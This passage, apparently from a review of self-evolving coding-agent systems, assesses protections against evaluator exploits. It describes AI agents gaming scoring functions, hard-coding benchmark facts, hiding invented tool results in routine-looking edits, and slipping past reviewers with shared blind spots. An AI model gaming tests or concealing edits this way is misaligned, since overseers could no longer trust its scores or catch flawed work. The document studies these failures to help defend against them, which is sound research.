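The whole protected boundary was in place during this run, and both scores came from running the code. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which used scores from the same tasks the edits were meant to pass. They do not explain how insecure code withstood the attacks, and they report no held-out score for this variant, so their explanation depends on their reading of the logs.

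A milder form of the problem appeared when the Darwin Gödel Machine ran on the same tasks with functionality and security combined into one score. Some child agents hard-coded properties of the search tasks. One assumed that every vulnerability was an out-of-bounds read in code that decodes UTF-8 text, another listed only fixes for out-of-bounds writes, and a third expected a particular buffer-size error. Each was right often enough on the search tasks to survive, but had little chance on tasks with other faults.

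Yu and colleagues did not find such children in their own system's runs. They credit an operation that looks for built-in assumptions and removes them from the general part of the scaffold. For example, if a tool assumes that a web application always uses a certain port, the operation can make the tool look up the port instead. Facts that the agent cannot look up go into a separate folder, which the system loads only for the relevant benchmark. The direct evidence is thin. In two comparisons on six tasks, adding the operation led to one more solved task each time.

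### Testing on other tasks

Held-out tasks can reveal such specialisation. The table shows the percentage of SecRepoBench tasks on which each agent's code was both functional and secure:

| System | Search tasks | Held-out, same kinds of crash | Held-out, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 53.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
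| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine looks better than Meta-Harness on the search tasks, but it does slightly worse than the original agent on the 30 tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash. Harmony Harness solves nine more of those 30 tasks than the original agent.

The security score of Yu and colleagues' system rose by 36.6 points on the search tasks but by only 20 on unfamiliar crashes, so nearly half of the apparent gain did not carry over. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose by 20 points on the search tasks and not at all on unfamiliar crashes. Yu and colleagues therefore judge security on tasks outside the search and disregard their own search score of 93.3%.

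The pattern was similar on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, where half of the security gain carried over. The scaffold evolved on BaxBench also produced functional and secure code on 87.4% of 357 short programming tasks in five languages, compared with 73.1% for Claude Code, an ordinary coding scaffold. This test is much larger, but it does not include the original agent.

The SecRepoBench figures are less certain than they look, because it is hard to tell how much the runs varied. Yu and colleagues describe every rate as an average of three runs, yet each rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 30. If the runs had differed, the average number of tasks would usually fall between whole numbers.

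The results may also be better than is typical. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 that gave each method the same budget. Evolved scaffolds did not consistently beat simple search methods that use the budget to solve the task itself, and their improvements carried over poorly to held-out tasks.

Holding out tasks leaves fewer for the search to learn from, and two thirds of the SecRepoBench tasks were held out. It also doesn't protect selection during the run, because Harmony Harness still chooses parents by their scores on the search tasks. An exploit could therefore spread for many generations before the held-out test exposed it.

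Using the held-out scores to choose programs would help the search, but those scores would no longer be an independent test of the chosen program. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a system that stores each accepted version and picks the one with the best score on a validation set. This is a sensible way to choose, but luck inflates the winner's validation score, so its real performance has to be measured on a further set of tasks. Statistical acceptance rules, such as the one in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, can limit errors during the search, but only errors as measured by the evaluator's own scores.

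### Safety as a separate objective

If one score combines safety with performance, selection can trade one for the other. Suppose a parent scores 70% on functionality and 60% on security, and its child scores 80% and 55%. The average rises from 65% to 67.5%, so a system that uses the average accepts the less secure child.

Harmony Harness keeps the two scores apart and compares each with the best value that any program has reached so far. It calculates

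g = max<sub>j</sub> λ<sub>j</sub>(z<sub>j</sub> − f<sub>j</sub>),

where f<sub>j</sub> is a program's score on objective *j*, z<sub>j</sub> is the best score so far on that objective, and λ<sub>j</sub> is its weight. A lower g is better. If the best scores so far are 80% for functionality and 90% for security, the parent falls short by 10 and 30 points. With equal weights of one half, its g is 15. The child falls short by 0 and 35 points, so its g is 17.5 and the system rejects it. The child could succeed only by improving on security, where the parent is furthest behind.

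The system uses several sets of weights at once and keeps the best program for each. It would still accept the insecure child under a set that strongly favours functionality, so such programs can remain in the population as parents. At the end, the system compares the lower of each program's two scores and returns the program for which it is highest.

Yu and colleagues compared this rule with others, keeping the rest of the system the same. The original agent's security score was 56.7%:

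| Rule for accepting a child | Functionality | Security | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Fixed minimum for security | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted average | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Separate objectives | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The fixed minimum did little for security because programs that meet it gain no further advantage from being safer. But these scores come from the search tasks, which Yu and colleagues reject as evidence of security. They do not report how the four rules compare on held-out tasks.

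Security and functionality also rarely conflicted in these experiments. By the last generation of one SecRepoBench run, a single program was best at both on the search tasks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the two objectives separate should matter most where they conflict, and that they have not yet tested this.

In *Masked Erosion*, deleting certain safeguards improved performance a lot. A separate safety score should help with this kind of conflict between performance and safety. However, the score counts only harm that the tests reveal, so it would miss a deletion masked by another safeguard. The method also needs a good safety test for every task. In secure coding, that test is a working attack, but few other fields have anything as clear.

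### Review before reproduction

A reviewer can look for exploits that raise the score without touching the evaluator. In Vesper, the system that Ishibashi and colleagues used to pack 26 circles into a square, a second agent reads each new program after its evaluation and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring function. Flagged programs cannot become parents.

They ran each version twice with a budget of 40 million tokens. The score is the sum of the circles' radii, and the best human result is 2.6340:

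| Model writing the programs | Review | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Elsewhere, Ishibashi and colleagues report 29 flagged programs out of 352 (8.2%) for the first row. When the agents could also look up earlier attempts in a database, the reviewer flagged 16.6% of GPT-5.2-codex's programs.

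Without review, GPT-5.2-codex produced programs with scores above ten billion, so there were clearly exploits to catch. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged, so the share of programs it flagged does not measure its accuracy. The reviewer always ran on the weaker model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, even when GPT-5.2-codex wrote the programs.

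Review did not lead to better packings. For the runs without it, Ishibashi and colleagues simply ignored every score above 3 when they picked out the best result. The best valid score was the same as with review, and in the version with the database it was slightly higher. They applied this limit only after the search, so the exploits had stayed in the population as possible parents. The search still found an excellent packing, which is some evidence against their own warning that one inflated score can make the rest of a search meaningless. (Vesper divides its programs among five largely separate groups, which may have helped.)

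The limit works because geometry rules out a score above 3. A similar limit would not help with coding agents, because an agent that exploits its tests can score 100%, and so might one that doesn't.

Review uses part of the budget. With GPT-5.2-codex, the runs with review produced about a quarter fewer programs. With the weaker model, the reviewer found nothing and the best scores were lower, though two runs are too few to be sure review was the reason.

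Other designers use reviewers to look for overfitting. In *HarnessEvolve*, a separate agent checks each change for leaked test data. It also rejects any change that adds too many worked examples to the prompt.

Yu and colleagues have a language model read the difference between parent and child, along with the stated reason for the edit, and estimate the risk of overfitting from 0 to 1. They withhold the logs of failed tasks because a reviewer that sees a real failure can justify almost any edit that addresses it. They also designed a test of this reviewer that adds known overfits to real programs, ranging from a project's name written into the code to a rule that sounds reasonable but holds only for the search tasks. The test also includes harmless edits that look suspicious, such as a general tool named after the benchmark. They report no detection rates.

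### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Yu and colleagues point out that their reviewer and the model that writes the edits come from the same model family. A model that writes an edit because it seems general will probably also judge that edit to be general.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of exploits will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they have the same blind spots.

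Even a small miss rate matters in a population. The best auditor in the tampering audit found 86.7% of planted edits. If Vesper's reviewer caught exploits at the same rate, its 29 detections would imply that about four more got through. The systems carrying those exploits could become parents, and their descendants would inherit exploits that this reviewer tends to miss.

Non-AI checks avoid some of these shared errors but have their own gaps. *Evo-Bench* scans the web pages and command output that reach the task-solving agent for known signs of leaked answers, and scores any affected attempt as zero. MiniMax M3 got past this scan, but a language model that reviewed the complete logs caught it later, and the researchers corrected the score. They do not report how reliable that review is.

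The same concern applies to evaluators that change along with the programs. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a second survey with the same main title but a different subtitle, covers agents that control robots. It warns that if a system optimises its reward and behaviour together, a higher score may only mean the agent has learned to exploit the reward.

### Evaluators that go out of date

A fixed evaluator avoids this problem but becomes less useful as programs improve. Suppose a benchmark has 90 sound tasks and 10 that a program can pass only by exploiting a flaw. A program that passes 30 tasks without exploits has 60 sound ones left to solve, so the flawed tasks make up 14% of the possible gains. Once it passes 88, only two sound tasks remain. The flawed tasks then make up 83% of the possible gains, so selection mostly rewards exploits even though the evaluator has not changed.

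Wei and colleagues therefore recommend continually validating programs on new tasks and remeasuring the evaluator's error whenever the evaluator changes. Developers also have to retest the archive after each change, because scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, the first of the two surveys, recommends recording the evaluator's version with every accepted and rejected candidate.

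Someone must also be able to cross the protected boundary to update the evaluator. If another AI system does this, its changes need protection and review too.

### Rollback

A system that keeps earlier versions can discard a bad edit. Yu and colleagues' system runs a few checks on every child before the full evaluation, such as whether the code loads and whether the agent can complete a simulated task. If the child fails, the model gets one chance to repair it. If it fails again, the system restores the parent. The checks use no language model and take a few seconds to a few minutes.

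Such checks catch broken programs, but a worse program can run perfectly well. Someone then has to notice the decline and choose which version to restore. The *Evo-Bench* researchers examined three of their lower-scoring models, all of which could go back to any earlier version:

| Improving model | Best validation score | Score of the version it submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7 | 45.4 |
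| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.5 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Only Kimi restored its best version. Qwen attributed most of its decline to noise, although three evaluations of identical code had differed by only 2.2 points. DeepSeek dismissed its best result as an outlier without retesting that version.

The researchers suggest restoring the best version automatically. This would have avoided both mistakes if the high scores were accurate, but the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. Retesting the top few versions before choosing one would be safer, though it requires more evaluations.

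Restoring the scaffold may also leave traces of the bad version elsewhere. Wei and colleagues note that a complete recovery has to include any skills, memories and stored results that the agent derived from that version. If other teams have copied a faulty procedure, somebody has to find and withdraw those copies. Rollback also can't repair a worn robot arm or restore a patient's missed chance of treatment.

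### Human approval

Wei and colleagues recommend that a qualified person approve changes with serious consequences before they take effect, such as an agent's revisions to the rules for sorting patients by urgency. They do not measure how many bad changes this would stop.

Having human reviewers approve every edit would be slow, and reviewers can be wrong. For example, the edit that hid invented tool results in the Darwin Gödel Machine looked like routine tidying. If human approval decides which programs reproduce, selection also favors programs that win approval, and Harris expects deception to spread in that situation.

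People can focus on permissions instead. Wei and colleagues argue that an agent that creates a new ability should not thereby gain permission to use it. An agent might write itself a payment tool, for example, but a person would still have to grant access to the account. They also recommend keeping emergency stops and limits on force and speed outside the code that a robot can edit, so that these protections hold even if a reviewer misunderstands an edit.

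### Preventing an exploit or only detecting it

A protected evaluator works even if nobody notices an attempt to change it, whereas a reviewer or held-out test has to detect the problem, and detecting it earlier helps more. Vesper's reviewer acts before a program can reproduce, so any exploit it catches is not passed on. The later review in *Evo-Bench* corrected MiniMax M3's final result but came too late to change which edits the model had built on.

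Prevention is therefore better for known problems, such as a program that rewrites its tests, but it covers only the failures designers have anticipated. Yu and colleagues found their insecure agent with the perfect score by reading its logs, after all their preventive measures had failed to stop it.

Once a detector decides which programs reproduce, selection also favours programs that the detector misses. A check that never influences selection avoids this, but it cannot guide the search. Designers can use some checks during the search and hold back at least one until the end. According to the survey that covers robots, few systems combine independent validation with checks for lost abilities, records of where changes came from, and rollback.

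| Protection | Failure addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protected boundary | Programs change the evaluator, tests or records | Good for direct tampering: without it, scores went to 100%. It did not stop the insecure agent with a perfect score. |
| Held-out tasks | Programs suit only the search tasks | Good: they exposed false gains on two benchmarks, though with only about 30 tasks per set. |
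| Safety as a separate objective | Selection trades safety for performance | Limited: one study of secure coding, with few real conflicts between the objectives. |
| Independent review | Programs exploit an intact evaluator | Limited: Vesper's reviewer flagged many programs, but its error rates are unknown and the final results were no better. |
| Rollback | A bad edit stays in use | Mixed: it restores code, but two of the three models examined did not go back to their best version. |
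| Human approval | An edit has serious effects that tests may miss | Weak: Wei and colleagues recommend it without measuring its effect. |
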